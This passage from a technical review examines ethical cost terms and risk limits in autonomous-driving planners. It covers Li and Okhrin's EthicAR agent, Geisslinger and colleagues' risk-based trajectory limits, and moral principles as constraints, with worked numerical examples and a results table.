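In practice the effect may be small, because the car can rarely add a little risk to one person without adding some to others, and the reward for progress along the road also influences the choice. The terms also avoid the worst result of the 2020 egalitarian rule. When the harms from that rule's forced dilemma are entered into the first two terms with equal weights, holding speed has a cost of 3.9, while speeding up and hitting both pedestrians has a cost of 5.6. If the vehicle holds its speed, the cost would still fall as pedestrian 2's harm rose above zero, but only up to 0.385, the harm of the next safest road user.

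A designer could remove the problem by keeping w_E below half of w_B. Li and Okhrin don't give a reason for equal weights, and they mention adding weights for pedestrians and cyclists as an easy extension. Those extra weights would not fix the equality term unless the designer also checked the ratio of w_E to w_B.

### Severity without likelihood

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the collision probability out of the largest-harm term to distinguish a likely bruise from an unlikely death, which can have the same risk when probability is multiplied by harm. They add the exponent γ to reduce the term's influence, because the omitted probabilities are usually low.

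Ignoring probability completely leads to strange choices. Suppose one manoeuvre is certain to hit somebody and cause a harm of 0.15, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a harm of 0.5. With two road users, weights of 3.33 and γ = 1, the certain collision has a cost of 1.25 and the remote one has a cost of 1.67. The planner would choose the certain collision, although its expected harm is 300,000 times as large. The two costs are almost equal with γ = 2, but Li and Okhrin don't include a value for γ in their list of cost parameters.

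The term's effect also depends on which collisions it counts. If it included every nearby road user, it would push the car to slow down around people even when a collision was unlikely, which might be good. But Li and Okhrin observe that the cost is close to zero for most of training, with occasional spikes. The term therefore probably counts only collisions that pass the overlap check, in which case a small change in a predicted path can switch it from zero to its full value.

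### Training on recorded traffic

Li and Okhrin trained their agents in the MetaDrive simulator on 1,300 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. Training lasted 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second each. They then tested the agents on 75 scenes not used in training.

The cost is calculated from a neural network's predictions for other vehicles and, for pedestrians and cyclists, from the positions they later occupied in the recording, with some random noise added. The agent never receives these future positions as input, so it has to learn from the resulting costs which situations are dangerous. It does receive perfect information about the present, but only for the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists.

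Because the cost is nearly always zero, an agent that learns from randomly chosen moments sees very few dangerous ones. Li and Okhrin use prioritised replay, which replays stored moments more often if the agent's predictions of reward or cost were badly wrong. EthicAR also has a memory of recent observations.

They compared an "ethical" mode, which uses the full cost, with a "selfish" mode, which counts only the average risk to the car itself, weighted by 10. Another agent, LSTMSAC, has no limit. One version ignores the cost, and another subtracts the ethical cost from the reward, so other rewards can offset harm. The table gives average risks in the test scenes, with the limit set to 0.6 for every agent that has one.

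| Agent | Treatment of harm | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMSAC, standard | No cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| LSTMSAC, ethical | Price in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| EthicAR without memory, ethical | Limit | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| EthicAR without prioritised replay, ethical | Limit | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| EthicAR, selfish | Limit | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR, ethical | Limit | 0.071 | 0.029 |

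The full agent reduces the risk to others by 82% compared with the standard agent. The selfish agent achieves 91% of that reduction, even though its cost function excludes harm to anyone outside the car. Li and Okhrin's explanation is that avoiding danger to the car also protects the other party, which is plausible because most crashes involve two parties. The result also means that the ethical terms add fairly little in ordinary traffic. Cases where the interests of the people in the car conflict with a pedestrian's would test those terms better, because a pedestrian can do hardly any harm to the people in a car.

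More surprisingly, the ethical agent is safer for its own passengers than the selfish one. Li and Okhrin take this as evidence that considerate driving benefits everyone. They may be right, but the limit could also explain the result. A constrained MDP does not reward reducing a cost further once it is below the limit. The same limit of 0.6 is probably easier to meet when the cost counts only the car's own risk, so the selfish agent may have needed to reduce that risk less. At a limit of 1.0 the order reverses, with a risk to the car of 0.025 for the selfish agent and 0.031 for the ethical one.

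The results also don't show that a limit works better than a price. Agents with a limit that lack either prioritised replay or memory put others at slightly more risk than the agent with a price. The agent with a price has memory, but it can't use the same replay priorities because they are calculated from a separate cost, which it lacks. Li and Okhrin also tried only one price for each kind of cost, and a higher price might have reduced the risk further.

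Tightening the limit from 1.0 to 0.75 and then 0.6 lowered the full ethical agent's risk to others from 0.099 to 0.088 and then 0.071. A tighter limit did not always help the selfish agent, whose risk to others was 0.119, 0.157 and 0.099 at the same three limits. Training also does not guarantee that an agent will stay within the limit. With a limit of 1.0, only the full ethical agent met it in training, while the versions without memory or replay kept exceeding it. All of them earned similar rewards, so keeping to the limit does not seem to have made EthicAR much worse at driving.

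The limit of 0.6 has no obvious meaning outside the training software. Two road users with risks of 0.10 and 0.02 add 0.47 to the cost in a tenth of a second, even without the largest-harm term. A regulator could not use the published figures to convert the limit into injuries per million kilometres, so it loses much of its advantage over a penalty in the reward.

Li and Okhrin also describe four test scenes. In one, the car follows a cyclist while the opposite lane is congested. The other agents try to overtake with little room, but EthicAR stays behind and keeps the risk to others at or below about 0.1. In another, a car turns from a side road into EthicAR's path. EthicAR gives way even though it has priority, while the standard agent and the one without prioritised replay collide with the turning car. These scenes show the intended behaviour, but four chosen examples can't show how often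 it occurs.

Li and Okhrin (2025) revised the paper in November 2025 and retitled it *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. They report that their policy reduces the frequency of conflicts by 25–45% at matched task success, across two benchmarks and five random seeds, while comfort stays within 5%. Matching task success makes this a more careful result than the 82% in the earlier version, because an agent can always reduce risk by completing fewer drives. Conflict frequency is also easier to interpret than a composite risk score, although it indicates less about how badly someone would be hurt.

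### Moral principles as limits on a policy

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) treats a moral principle as a test that a whole policy passes or fails, so a limit need not be a number. The planner looks for the best policy among those that pass. Under one such principle, a policy fails if it could reach a forbidden state. Under another, neglecting duties incurs penalties and a policy fails if its expected penalty is above a tolerance, which makes the problem essentially a constrained MDP.

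Their driving experiment measures how much performance a car loses by following each principle. In the two-step example, the 0.05 limit on hitting the pedestrian lowers the car's score by 2.1 points if the car may choose at random and by 4.2 if it may not.

Separating the moral principle from the reward lets engineers change the reward to improve fuel use or comfort without changing the principle, and lets an ethicist examine the principle without understanding the reward. In a summed reward, any change to one part changes its weight relative to all the others.

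A strict ban on forbidden states works as poorly for driving as an infinite collision penalty does. Every manoeuvre carries some crash risk, so no policy can satisfy the ban. The designer has to treat very small probabilities as zero or set a tolerance, and the tolerance is a judgement about acceptable risk.

The Ethical MDP, presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in 2024, keeps moral values as separate components of the reward, so that a planner need not merge them with each other or with the task from the start. Applied to the two-step example, this would give each manoeuvre a row of figures instead of a total:

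| First action | Lost time and lane position | Chance of hitting the pedestrian | Chance of hitting the oncoming vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −4.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Swerve | −9.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The table shows who bears the risk, but it doesn't select a manoeuvre, because neither row is better in every column. The designer could go back to weights, or rank the values and consult a lower one only to break ties. With a ranking, though, a tiny improvement for the pedestrian would justify any extra risk, however large, for the people in the oncoming vehicle.

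### An acceptable average with rare disasters

EthicAR's limit applies to the expected total cost of a drive, so it permits a very bad drive as long as enough others are uneventful. Suppose one policy has a cost of 0.6 on every drive, and another has a cost of zero on 99 drives and 60 on the hundredth. Both average 0.6, so both meet the limit, but most people would see a moral difference between many slight risks and one catastrophe.

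Designers can instead limit the average harm in the worst drives. If the limit applied to the worst 1%, the policies would score 0.6 and 60, and only the first would pass. Some researchers train agents under constraints of this kind, though the designer has to choose what share of drives to include. Estimating the average also takes many more drives, because only one in a hundred counts toward it.

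Discounting also weakens the limit. The harm at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99 per tenth of a second, for example, a near miss ten seconds into the drive counts only 37% as much as the same near miss at the start. A pedestrian at the second junction therefore gets less protection than one at the first, only because of where the drive began.

Geisslinger and colleagues limit the risk of each trajectory instead of the average risk. Their planner generates many possible trajectories, calculates the risk of each to every road user, and treats a trajectory as valid only if the risk stays below a maximum acceptable value. In their example, the risk of overtaking some cyclists exceeds the maximum, so the car stays behind them. A low-risk journey earlier in the day cannot offset the risk of overtaking, so this limit protects an individual cyclist much better than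 a limit on the average.

The weakness of a limit per trajectory is that small permitted risks add up. Suppose the limit is one expected serious injury per million manoeuvres, and a car makes 100 manoeuvres a day at that limit. That gives one expected serious injury every 27 years for a single car, but about 37 a year for a fleet of 1,000. Controlling this requires a second limit on the total, which is roughly what a constrained MDP provides.

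Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication of the right maximum risk, but add that the public will probably expect automated cars to be considerably safer. They leave the number to society and point out that speed limits and rules on following distance already set one implicitly. Among options below the maximum, their planner still weighs risk against mobility and comfort.

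### When nothing meets the limit

In a dilemma, every option may exceed the limit, and the formula for a constrained MDP doesn't specify what to do then. In the two-step example, the lowest available chance of hitting the pedestrian is 0.01. If the limit were 0.005, λ would keep rising until the car swerved every time. That is the best the car can do for the pedestrian, but it would happen only because the constraint counts nobody else. Limits of 0.04 for both the pedestrian and the oncoming vehicle could not both be met, because the chances of hitting them always add up to 0.10.

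EthicAR has a different problem, because its limit applies to the average over many drives. One unavoidable crash doesn't necessarily break the limit, and the limit doesn't specify what the agent should do in that crash. The agent's choice depends instead on the balance it learned between the reward and the cost multiplied by λ. The equality and largest-harm terms therefore affect who is hit, as does any progress the car can still make.

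The 2023 contractarian rule still ranks road users when its danger threshold fails, because valences then influence whose harm the planner reduces first. The threshold had seemed to make this ranking unnecessary.

Geisslinger and colleagues sort possible paths into four levels: valid, above the maximum acceptable risk, leading to a collision, and physically impossible. The planner always chooses from the best level available. When no path is valid, it ignores mobility and comfort and compares the remaining paths by their risk cost alone. This ensures that the car doesn't hit someone to save time, but it also means that the weights in the risk cost determine which path the car takes.

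That cost contains a term, which EthicAR leaves out, that gives less weight to people responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule. This is partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars that they expect to stop. Each person has a responsibility value r between 0 and 1, and the planner subtracts r times that person's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues intend this to reduce the weight of a responsible person's risk without ever leading the planner to increase that risk for no benefit.

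The formula in their 2022 preprint doesn't achieve this. It divides the sum of everyone's risks by the number of road users but doesn't divide the discount for responsibility. With four road users, a person's risk therefore adds a quarter of its value to the cost, while a responsibility of 0.5 subtracts half of the full risk. Without the equality and largest-harm terms, the cost would fall as the car put a jaywalking pedestrian in more danger. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, and dividing the discount by the number of road users would correct it.
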